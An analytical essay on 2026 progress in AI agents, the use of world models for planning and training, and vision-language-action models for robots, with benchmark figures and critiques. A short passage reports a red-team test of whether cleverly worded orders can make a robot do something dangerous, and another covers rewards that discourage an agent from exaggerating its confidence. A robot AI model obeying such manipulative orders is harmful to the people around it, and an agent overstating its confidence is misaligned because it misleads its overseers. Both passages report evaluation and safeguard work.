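Language models can now sometimes use tools well enough to do hours of work unaided, which was still mostly a hope in 2023. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's research tasks. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

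Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work, because they favour tasks with a clear-cut result. OpenAI's figures support him on the level of ability, since they imply a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with METR's reported week. They support him less on the trend. In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate roughly doubled or more in seven months. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, that is slower than METR's latest trend but about as fast as its original one.

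Agents still score poorly on tests with a strict standard of completion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, published a set of long professional tasks in November and let most models use their makers' own harnesses. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news article, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12%, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%. Safety filters held both models back in some fields. But every model scored zero in law, and all but one scored zero in finance. Consistency is improving on narrower work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts.

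The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a rough check of the claim that this kind of progress comes from better connections. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in the same harness raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing Astra's harness added another 37 points. Both gains are large, but the better model contributed more. The split would probably be different if the harness were changed first, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of closed puzzles with fixed rules.

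The language model's skill with tools comes from training on tool use. Although calls connect the parts of the finished system, the model has already adapted to the tools, much as an adapter does. The claim is therefore partly right about tool use. Integration has brought large gains, but developers obtained many of them by changing the language model itself. They have no equally effective way to train it for tasks whose outcomes can't be checked automatically.

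## Letting an agent use a world model to plan

An agent that already calls tools such as calculators and browsers could also call a world model to predict what an action would do before taking it. Connecting the two takes little code, but getting the agent to benefit from the predictions has been much harder.

### Agents with a perfect predictor

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave this tool to nine models that handle both text and images. At each turn, the agent A picks an action aₜ and where to try it:

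(cₜ, aₜ) = A(Tₜ), where cₜ is either E or W.

E is the real environment, W is the world model, and Tₜ is the record of everything that has happened so far, real or simulated. If the agent chooses W, the predicted result is added to the record and the environment doesn't change.

In four of the eight tasks, the agent had to act. It had to cross a frozen lake, laid out as a grid, without falling through the ice, find its way through rooms, move objects with a simulated robot arm, or push boxes onto marked squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. In these tasks W was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate and any failure came from how the agent used them. A conventional search program with the same copy of the frozen lake could have tried routes until it found a safe one. The other four tasks were sets of questions about pictures, mostly about where things are in space.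 For these, W was Wan2.1, a video generator that makes mistakes.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model consulted W at least once and its success rate on the four action tasks.

| Model | Consulted W: action tasks | Consulted W: picture questions | Success without W | Success with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 9.7 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 0.2 | 40 | 36 |
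| GPT-5-mini | 61.1 | 0.9 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6 | 36.8 | 35 | 27 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.1 | 36.4 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2 | 0.6 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1 | 1.2 | 37 | 33 |

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that make their predictions in text, cites this study as finding that some agents consult a world model in fewer than 1% of episodes. The rate was that low for five of the agents, but only on the picture questions. On the action tasks, the lowest rate was 6.6%.

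Reluctance to consult the predictor was therefore not the main problem. Llama-4-Maverick consulted it in almost every episode, and its success rate fell the most, by eight points. The usage figures imply 684 episodes per model. With that many, a drop of eight points is very unlikely to be chance, but the GPT-5 models' gains of one or two points could easily be. On the picture questions, average accuracy changed by at most a point. As with the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the interaction term is the change in success, and it was negative for six of the nine models.

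Performance got worse still when Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate actions before taking them. The researchers had GPT-4o classify the reasons for success and failure. On the action tasks, agents often got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress. On the picture questions, their vague requests produced ambiguous scenes. They also tended to simulate only their first guess, and a wrong guess could produce a plausible scene that seemed to confirm it. Simulating several rival guesses and comparing them with the evidence should work better.

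The set-up may explain some of the losses. In the algorithm as published, a simulated move uses up one of the agent's limited turns, as a real move does, so looking ahead leaves fewer turns to act. The agents also had instructions and demonstrations but were not trained to use a predictor. Average success rose only for the GPT-5 models, the newest in the test. They date from 2025, so current models may do better.

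### A predictor that is slightly wrong

Outside such experiments, predictors make mistakes, and planning can magnify them. Suppose an agent repairs the heating by letting in a little water at a time and checking the gauge. This method works 80% of the time. The agent then gets a world model and draws up 20 quicker plans. One is certain to work, and the other 19 would flood the kitchen. The model predicts each plan's outcome correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The agent picks at random from the plans that the model predicts will succeed, and uses its old method if there are none.

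The good plan passes with probability 0.95, and on average about one bad plan passes too (19 × 0.05 = 0.95). If the good plan has passed, the agent picks it with probability

(1 − 0.95²⁰) / (20 × 0.05) = 0.64,

which averages over the possible numbers of bad plans. Its overall chance of success is therefore

0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.80 ≈ 0.62.

The second term covers the rare cases in which no plan passes. A perfect predictor would raise success from 80% to 100%, but one that is right 95% of the time lowers it to 62%. The predictor would need to be right almost 98% of the time to keep success at 80%. The agent examines many plans and acts only on favourable predictions, so the model's few false predictions of success strongly affect what it does.

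The same predictor, however, raises success to 92% when a failed plan does no damage and the agent can still use its old method afterwards. A flawed world model is thus most useful where mistakes do little harm, even though people most want predictions for high-stakes decisions.

### When to ask

Li and colleagues say that a working connection between an agent and a world model requires deciding when to query the model, how far to trust it, and how to make corrections when a prediction is wrong, and they name a method for each decision.

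*When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AVIC, the method for the first decision. It was built for questions about space, such as what a person would see after turning left when the photograph shows only the view ahead. A policy model first decides whether the photograph is enough, by majority vote over five attempts. If the vote is to imagine, the policy model proposes short camera movements, each built from up to six steps such as a nine-degree turn or a move of 25 centimetres. The world model renders the resulting views, a verifier picks the most useful sequence, and another model answers the question.

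The table gives accuracy in percent on SAT-Real, a set of questions about real photographs. The always-on method, MindJourney, explores imagined views for every question.

| Model that answers | No world model | Always on | AVIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 59.3 | 66.7 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| o1 | 74.6 | 77.3 | 85.3 |

AVIC made about one call or fewer per question, compared with 12.34 for the always-on method. Judging from the percentages, the test had only 150 questions, so GPT-4.1's lead over the always-on version is three questions. The evidence for fewer calls is therefore much stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

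An analysis of the always-on method helps to explain the saving. The model needed imagined views to answer correctly in only 14% of cases, and in 54% it was right without them. With GPT-4.1, one imagined view raised accuracy from 74% to 76% and two raised it to 80%, but adding more brought no further improvement and eventually lowered accuracy.

These world models helped, whereas the one for picture questions in Qian and colleagues' study hardly did. One likely reason is that AVIC specifies exact camera movements, which leave less room for misunderstanding than a verbal request to a video generator. AVIC also uses separate models or prompts for deciding, checking and answering.

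Yu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small policy model with 7 billion weights to make the first decision. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer, and loses 0.1 for each camera step and 0.5 for a wrong answer given without imagination. Without the last penalty, the model would lose nothing for a wrong answer if it skipped imagination but 0.3 if it imagined three steps, so it learns to skip too often. With GPT-4o answering, accuracy was 62.7% without the penalty and 77.3% with it.

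The trained policy consulted the world model on 92% of the questions, which shows that a policy can use a world model often and still use it well. It was selective mainly about which views to imagine, using 3.6 per question compared with 8.9 for the always-on method.

### How far to trust the answer

Whether an agent can trust a prediction matters most when checking it takes a long time. For example, an agent in a machine-learning contest writes programs that train models on a dataset, and one run can take up to nine hours. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which of two such programs would score higher, given the code, the task and a written report on the data.

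DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode was a weak predictor. It picked the better program in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program. When it had to pick the best of five programs, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Running both programs and comparing their scores on the agent's own validation data identified the better one in only 72.2% of pairs.

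Zheng and colleagues therefore gave the predictor a limited role in their agent, FOREAGENT. The agent writes ten candidate programs, and the language model compares them in pairs and gives a confidence score for each judgement. The agent filters out judgements that score below 0.7, which is useful because judgements with higher scores were right more often. It then runs the most promising program and continues from the actual result, so a bad prediction wastes a run but the error shows up in the result.

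On five scientific tasks, FOREAGENT reached its best performance about six times as fast as an agent without the predictor. It explored 3.2 times as many candidates and improved its standing against human competitors by 6%. Five tasks with three runs each are a small sample, but the result fits the heating example. Even a mediocre predictor can help if it only narrows the options and the agent can then test them without harm.

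### How to correct a mistake

For the third decision, Li and colleagues point to *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), which describes WAC, a system for agents that use websites. The agent proposes several clicks or entries, and a world model predicts the page each would lead to. A judge then gives each proposal a confidence score and a reason. If every score is too low, the agent gets the proposals and reasons back and proposes new actions. Earlier systems could only choose the best of the original proposals, even when all were bad.

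Li and colleagues report that WAC consistently did better than such systems on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve interpreting screenshots. WAC looks only one action ahead, which limits the build-up of errors but means it can miss a click that causes a problem three pages later.

WAC corrects the agent's action but not the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a good click will fail, the system may lead the agent to abandon it. Correcting the model requires comparing its predictions with what actually happens. In *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent forecasts the result of the next check on its code and marks the forecast TRUST or ABSTAIN. It then runs the check, and software compares the result with the forecast. The agent can also mark a confident forecast of failure as TRUST, so correctly predicting a failed check counts as a success. These checked forecasts can be used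 to train the agent to predict better.

Li and colleagues describe a related method, Dyna-Mind, in which an agent carries out its imagined plan and then receives the true results as feedback. Agents whose simulations were more accurate also completed more tasks. This correlation is encouraging, but more capable agents may simply be better at both simulating and completing tasks.

### Using the predictor in training

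AVIC, FOREAGENT and WAC all use a predictor while the agent is working. A world model can also help train the agent beforehand, as in Dreamer 4. Alibaba's Qwen Team tested two ways of doing this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026).

Qwen-AgentWorld is a language model trained to predict how a digital environment will respond to an action. It covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines, websites and Android phones. It represents screens as text, listing buttons and other elements instead of drawing pixels. The team trained it on more than 10 million recorded interactions in three stages. The model first learned how environments change, then learned to reason before predicting, and finally was rewarded for accurate predictions. The larger of its two versions has 397 billion weights.

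In the first design, the world model is a separate simulator. An agent sends it an action, receives a simulated response and learns by reinforcement learning, without a real computer or website. The trainers can also specify particular difficulties, such as a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, so that a large software package downloads normally and then fails to install. The agent can practise handling this failure, which might rarely occur in real environments, as often as necessary.

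In the second design, one model both predicts and acts. It first learns to predict environments, then trains as an agent starting from those weights. This later training uses no separate simulator. The hope is that learning how a terminal responds to commands will also help the model choose better ones.

| | Separate simulator | One model for both |
|---|---|---|
| Role of prediction | Provides an environment to practise in | Prepares the agent's weights before it learns to act |
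| Reported gains | Improvement on tests of tool use, web research and personal assistance; controlled simulations gave better results than real environments alone | Improvement on seven agent benchmarks, including tests of programming and command-line work |
| Main risks | Unrealistic responses in unfamiliar situations; mismatched formats | Errors in prediction can affect how the agent learns to act; the two skills compete for capacity |

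The gains are the developer's own results, and the Qwen Team presents the designs as complementary, so the table does not show which design is better. The risks come from Li and colleagues' general discussion of such designs. They add that a separate simulator can serve many agents, which makes the resources it needs easier to justify.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that an agent able to predict feedback can in principle do no worse than one that can't. This is reasonable for an ideal agent, which could ignore unhelpful predictions. But the argument may fail in practice, since Qian and colleagues' agents had perfect predictions available and still did worse.

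Other studies also support simulated practice. Li and colleagues report that agents trained on 1,000 simulated examples did as well as agents trained on the same number of real ones. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, they report that reinforcement learning worked better in simulation than in the real environment. This may be because a simulator is more consistent and easier to explore.

But practice in an unrealistic simulator can produce misplaced confidence. Simulated users, for example, are often too helpful. When researchers replaced GPT-4o, instructed to play the user, with a model trained on 384,000 real conversations, the agents' success rate dropped sharply. Simulators also become less reliable when an agent explores situations missing from their training data, which will happen more often as the agent gets better at exploring.

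### Teaching an agent to forecast

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 2 billion weights to write a short forecast before each action. The forecast describes how the task is likely to develop under the current plan and estimates the chance of success.

Simply showing the model examples of such forecasts after its main training did not work well. It learned to write them in the right format, but the content was often wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this the format-capability gap, and they use three stages to close it:

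1. During mid-training, a large stage of training between general pre-training and the final stages, the model learns from records of agents at work. At random points, the records contain a summary of what happened next and an estimate of the chance of success.
2. The model then learns from examples that always place a forecast, in a fixed format, before the action.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for completing the task, for predicting events that actually occur, and for accurate estimates of success.

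The reward for an estimate q is

I − (q − I)²,

where I is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time. If it always claims 90% confidence, it earns 0.99 on successes and −0.81 on failures, an average of 0.09. If it states 50%, it earns 0.75 and −0.25, an average of 0.25. Honest estimates therefore pay better. This matters because the training also favours steps with high stated confidence, which would otherwise encourage the agent to exaggerate.

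Zhang and colleagues' results let us calculate an interaction term for two of the ingredients, mid-training that includes the future summaries and forecasts before each action. The table gives average scores on seven sets of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. All four versions of the agent were trained with the same ordinary form of reinforcement learning.

| | Acts without a forecast | Writes a forecast first |
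|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mid-training | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Mid-training with future summaries | 45.2 | 49.1 |

The term is 49.1 − 47.0 − 45.2 + 46.1 = 3.0 points. Future summaries lowered the score by 0.9 points when the agent wrote no forecasts, but raised it by 2.1 points when the agent did. On competition mathematics, the same calculation gives 0.6 points, which is too small to mean much.

The special rewards in the third stage raised the search score to 50.6, compared with 48.4 for the best method without the new mid-training. On mathematics, the averages were 29.5% and 28.6% respectively. These are modest improvements in a very small model, and larger models may already have learned some of this foresight from their ordinary training.

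### Training time and acting time

The systems described so far differ in when the predictor affects the agent's choices.

| System | During training | While acting |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | The agent practises in imagined sequences | The trained policy acts without simulating alternatives |
| V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm | The predictor learns from recordings | The planner compares hundreds of possible movements before each action |
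| Separate simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* | The simulator responds to the agent's practice actions | The agent acts without the simulator |
| AVIC | The basic version needs no new training | The system asks for imagined views when it expects them to help |
| Zhang and colleagues' agent | The model learns to forecast and act together | The model writes a forecast before each action |

If developers use the world model only in training, they run the simulations in advance, and the finished agent can react quickly. They can also test the agent in real environments before anyone relies on it, which gives them a chance to find bad habits it learned from a flawed model. But the agent has to handle a new situation with whatever it learned earlier, so it can't use the model to check, for example, whether a particular valve is likely to stick.

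A world model consulted during the task can take the present situation into account. But consulting it slows every decision, as it did for V-JEPA 2's robot arm, and a wrong prediction can affect the next action. The evidence so far favours using predictions in training instead, but the tests measured different things, and none gave the same agent the same world model both in training and during the task.

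### SIMA 2 and Genie

Google DeepMind has built systems that illustrate both roles. Genie 3, which it presented in August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a person or an agent move around in it. The company placed SIMA 2, a Gemini-based agent that plays video games from the screen image, in worlds that Genie 3 generated. Genie 3 served as the environment, producing the result of each action SIMA 2 took, but SIMA 2 didn't use it to compare actions beforehand. This arrangement is therefore closer to the separate simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* than to a planner, and it could give an agent an endless variety of worlds to practise in.

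Genie 4, announced on 27 October 2026, is more closely connected to language models because Gemini models steer its simulation. In a research demonstration, the language model Gemini 4 Argon divided a robot's task into steps and the world model Genie 4 simulated them. This is very nearly the combination that the claim about joined parts describes.

However, the simulation stays consistent for only about two minutes, and its contents drift. Two minutes may be long enough to preview a robot picking up a cup, but a boiler repair takes longer. The preview would also be misleading if a valve changed position between two simulated steps.

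No independent tests of either pairing have appeared. A useful test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the simulator, and count how often a simulation led it to abandon a plan that would have worked.

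## Controlling a robot body with a language model

A robot that follows instructions needs language, perception and action at the same time, and its surroundings keep changing while it computes. If it takes a minute to react to a sliding cup, the cup will already have fallen. An agent repairing a spreadsheet can take a minute over its next step because the cells don't change in the meantime, and most of its mistakes can be undone.

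### Gato and the question of transfer

Gato was the early example of joining language, perception and agency by training. According to *A Generalist Agent* (2022), DeepMind trained it on an unusually wide range of 604 tasks. The same weights played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The context determined whether the network produced text, button presses or joint torques, which are the turning forces at a robot's joints.

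Gato showed that one network can learn hundreds of skills, but not that the skills help one another. Critics made this point when they compared it to a disk drive full of specialists. Testing whether the skills help one another requires comparing Gato with networks that learned fewer tasks. DeepMind did try Gato on a few tasks that it had kept out of the training data. Earlier training on other tasks helped with some of them but not with an Atari boxing game.

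Gato also learned language from scratch, at the same time as its other tasks, so it had little general knowledge to use in controlling the robot arm. Later designers started with a network already trained on images and text, then trained it to control a robot.

### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, an instruction and usually the robot's own joint positions, and returns a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The main design choice is how to represent the movements.

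RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, represents a robot's movement commands as tokens. As Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, the method divides the range of each number in a command into bins and gives each bin its own token. The network can then learn to move the same way it learned to write, by predicting the next token.

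Suppose an arm needs seven numbers per command, six for its joints and one for its gripper, and receives 50 commands a second. The network then has to generate 350 tokens, one after another, for each second of movement. If a joint can turn full circle and its range is divided into 256 bins, each bin covers 1.4 degrees. At the end of a 70-centimetre arm, that is about 1.7 centimetres, which is too coarse for threading a screw.

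FAST, a later tokenizer, shortens the sequence. It represents each joint's path over the chunk as a mixture of slow and fast waves, rounds the strength of each wave, and gives each common combination of rounded values a single token. Even so, π0-FAST, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that uses this tokenizer, takes about 750 milliseconds on a powerful consumer graphics card to generate one second of movement.

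The company's π0 avoids tokens for its output. It adds a smaller set of weights, the action expert, to a pretrained vision-language model (the backbone). The two halves meet in the attention layers, much as BAGEL's two experts do. The action expert learns by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method that Transfusion uses for pictures. The training software mixes the correct chunk a with random noise ω,

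a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the correct movement). The expert f receives this mixture and has to estimate the difference between noise and movement, so its loss is

E‖ω − a − f(a_τ)‖².

To generate an action, the expert starts from noise and subtracts its estimate of ω − a in small steps. If the right angle for a joint is 30 degrees and the random start is −10, ω − a is −40. Subtracting a tenth of that ten times raises the joint's value by 4 degrees at each step until it reaches 30. The real expert isn't given the right angle, so it makes a new estimate at every step, using what the backbone has extracted from the images and the instruction.

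This method gives exact values instead of bins and produces the whole chunk at once. It also works when there are several good solutions. For example, a gripper may be able to pass a bottle on the left or the right. A network that learned the average of the two paths would knock the bottle over, but this method can produce either complete path, depending on its random start.

### Why the work splits into slow and fast parts

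π0 can produce new movements 10 times a second, while VLAs that generate tokens one by one manage about 1.3. The difference affects how old the robot's information is when it acts. During the 750 milliseconds that π0-FAST needs, an object moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 15 centimetres. In a tenth of a second, it travels two.

π0 is faster because the large backbone processes the images and the instruction only once per chunk. Only the small expert has to run repeatedly. When Driess and colleagues had robots clear a table, π0-FAST did well but took twice as long as their own model, which also uses an action expert.

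Deliberate planning is even slower. V-JEPA 2's planner took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and a language model that reasons before it answers can easily take longer. No robot can keep its balance at that pace. Designers therefore have one part of the system choose a goal every few seconds or minutes, while another part controls the robot's movements many times a second.

### When learning to move damages what the model knew

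When an action expert is added to a language model, ordinary training erases some of what the model had learned about words and pictures. The expert's weights are random at first, so its early errors are large and carry little useful information. Training propagates these errors back through the attention layers and adjusts the language model's weights too.

In one example from Driess and colleagues, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and grasped a piece of rubbish instead. It still moved the robot competently, but the instruction no longer influenced what it did. π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps as their improved model to reach similar performance on the table-clearing task.

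Freezing the backbone had worked for Flamingo, but it did not solve the problem for robots. A VLA with a frozen backbone scored 0%. The pretrained network had learned to describe scenes, but its representations evidently lacked what the expert needed to act in them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to build a general system by connecting finished parts, because at least in this case, one of the parts had to change.

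The remedy, knowledge insulation, lets the backbone change without exposing it to the expert's errors. It combines three measures:

1. The backbone learns to predict the robot's movements as FAST tokens, while the expert learns the same movements as continuous values.
2. The training data include ordinary pictures with text, so the backbone keeps practising its original skills.
3. A stop-gradient in the attention layers blocks the expert's errors. The expert can use the backbone's representations, but training it doesn't adjust the backbone's weights.

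The third measure replaces each backbone value z that the expert receives with sg(z), which equals z when the network computes its output but has a derivative of zero when training computes corrections to the weights. The two losses then adjust separate weights, so the builders don't have to balance them with a factor like Transfusion's λ. The finished robot uses only the expert's movements and never has to generate the slow tokens.

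Training on both kinds of output takes about 20% more computation per step, but it requires 7.5 times fewer steps than training π0, so the total computation is about a sixth as much. The insulated model also followed instructions better than π0 and did best at putting household items into a kitchen drawer, in a room that was not in its training data. Several other designs couldn't open the drawer.

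The gain is much less clear on standard benchmarks. On tabletop tasks with the public DROID robot set-up, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09, so the ranges overlap. The next table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks.

| Model | Layouts | Objects | Goals | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
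| π0-FAST | 96.4 | 96.8 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Insulated, trained on LIBERO only | 96.6 | 97.2 | 94.6 | 84.8 |
| Insulated, trained on many robots first | 98.0 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |

Averaged over the four columns, the better insulated model scores 94.3% and π0 94.2%. OpenVLA-OFT, which produces all its action values in parallel, beats both with 97.1%, but it performed worst overall of the models compared on the real table-clearing task. Insulation therefore seems to matter most when a robot has to choose between several sensible actions based on an instruction. In a familiar simulated scene, a model may be able to infer most of the task from the picture alone.

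The experiments also show that the stop-gradient is only partly responsible for how well the model follows instructions. A version without it also followed instructions well, as long as its training included ordinary pictures with text, so the two protections can partly replace each other. The pictures and text were especially important for objects that the robot had never handled, which is direct evidence that knowledge from the web can carry over to a robot's actions.

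Physical Intelligence tested its own method here, though it retrained the competing designs on its own data. Driess and colleagues concede that their model's instruction-following is "still far from perfect". They suspect it has learned which action usually goes with which scene in the training data.

### A planner that calls the controller as a tool

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models, which *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced and which both build on the Gemini 2.0 language model. One is a VLA, and the other is an "embodied reasoning" (ER) model, which interprets the scene and plans. The next-generation ER model can search the web and call a VLA or any other function that a developer defines, as Byrne and Xia (2025) explain in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*. It thus uses the robot's body as one more tool. The two models are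 joined by calls, even though each is itself a product of joint training.

Suppose the tenant has such a robot and asks it to get the heating back on. The ER model reads the pressure gauge through the camera, looks up the error code and sends the VLA an instruction such as "open the filling valve a quarter turn". The VLA turns this into arm movements while the ER model monitors the gauge and sends the next instruction when the needle reaches the right mark.

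The VLA in Gemini Robotics 1.5 also does some planning itself. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it can reason in text before it moves and break a longer instruction into short segments. This resembles the way BAGEL put its reasoning into text before drawing, which improved its results.

The planner has to know when a step is finished. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports two measurements of this ability. Given a frame of video, the new ER model assigned it to the correct fifth of the task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It also found the moment of a key event with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. One of the paper's examples is when to stop pouring coffee. If coffee flows at 30 millilitres a second, an error of 0.96 seconds would overfill or underfill the cup by about 29 millilitres, so the planner would be poor at judging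 when the cup is full.

Hansen and Xu also tested the planner with three controllers: a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person operating the robot remotely. The human operator serves as a control, because a person rarely fumbles a simple grasp and most of the remaining failures therefore come from the planner. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, with all three controllers.

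A separate planner is also easy to replace. Google recently compared ER 2 with Gemini 4 Argon, its newest language model, on a test of whether cleverly worded orders can make a robot do something dangerous. The share of attempts the system resisted rose from 82% to 99.5% according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), or from 73.5% to 98.8% according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. The two reports may refer to different scores from the same test. Either way, a better language model made the system harder to trick, though it can't improve the robot's grip in the same way.

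### What Gemini Robotics 2 adds

Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, controls a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier versions moved only the upper body at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it into a bin on a low shelf. The planner can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and can coordinate several robots. A smaller version runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

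Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the success rates from Google's charts.

| Robot | Task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3 |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4 |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7 |
| Apollo with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92 |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44 |
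| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40 |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36 |
| | Use a dustpan | 32 |
| Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | General pick and place | 74.2 |

The five SharpaWave figures are all multiples of 4%, which would be consistent with 25 trials per task. If so, the gap between the dustpan and the rubbish bag is only three trials and means little, but the gap between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is far too large to be due to chance. Both bulb tasks use the same hand and object, but screwing in requires the robot to line up the thread first.

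All these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't easily check them because only selected partners have access to the VLA, although anyone can use the ER model. Google DeepMind claims on its *Gemini Robotics* product page that the model completes tasks it was not trained on. However, Bonk (2026) reports in *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* that Google had trained it specifically for every task in the demonstration video, using remote operation, video examples and simulation. If so, Google DeepMind's claim may still be true, but the video provides no evidence for it.

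Observers also disagree about its speed. Hansen and Xu say the planner plans while the robot acts, which removes the "stop-and-think" pauses. But The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes slow robots that pause over moves people make without thinking.

Google has since announced a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented on 10 November as the company's most capable VLA. In a pilot on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them on trays in the order each car required. They succeeded 96% of the time. This is the strongest result in the family, because a factory is a harder setting than a laboratory and a second company was involved. However, the model had a few weeks of extra training beforehand. The 96% may also refer to single parts, in which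 case a tray of 20 would be right at the first attempt only 44% of the time, although the robot can fill some gaps itself.

Google reports laboratory success rates 30% to 100% higher than before on more than 200 tasks. In July, the four weakest SharpaWave tasks had success rates between 32% and 44%. If they improved by the same range, their rates would now be between 42% and 88%. On its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page, Google DeepMind nevertheless advertises "human-level dexterity", which Parada described as a goal in July.

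The new version runs on cloud servers, so every command arrives with a delay, according to UA.News's summary of an Ars Technica report. In the same summary, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% in the factory to be hard to close. Parada adds that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in one setting and the ability to do many different things.

### Missing data or missing architecture?

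Language models can now do hours of office work, but robots built on them still fail to seal a plastic bag more often than not. One explanation is that robots lack data. There is an enormous amount of written text, but no comparable archive of movements with the forces and joint angles that produced them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 learned partly from 5,000 hours of manipulation with touch data, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). That is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

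Google's results for the 2025 model fit this explanation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page reports scores on a scale where 1 means that the robot completed the task. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 when the instructions were new, and 0.54 when the robot had to adapt its movements. It performed well with new scenes and instructions, for which it could draw on web data, but that data couldn't help it adapt its movements.

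The other explanation is that the parts are built or connected wrongly. Driess and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they trained the competing designs on the same robot data. The frozen backbone's score of 0%, π0's slow training and its failure to follow instructions all came from the way the parts were joined. V-JEPA 2 also supports this explanation, because after training on ordinary video it needed very little robot data.

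Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) varies both the model version and the amount of training data per task. It compares the old and new versions of the small on-robot model on two robots that neither version had encountered before the final stage of training. The table gives success rates in percent with the least and the most training data per task, and the interaction term between the newer model and the extra data.

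| Robot | Old model, least data | Old model, most data | New model, least data | New model, most data | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 53.3 | 39.9 points |
| Dexmate | 13.3 | 33.3 | 24.4 | 75.6 | 31.2 points |

More data helped both models on both robots, but it helped the new one far more. On Dexmate, the extra data multiplied the odds of success by about 3 for the old model and by nearly 10 for the new one, so the new model's larger gain doesn't depend on the choice of scale. How much an hour of robot data helps evidently depends on the model trained on it. The difference may not come from the architecture, since the new model may also have had more or better data in its earlier training. Google acknowledges that the model generalises poorly to tasks unlike those in its training data.

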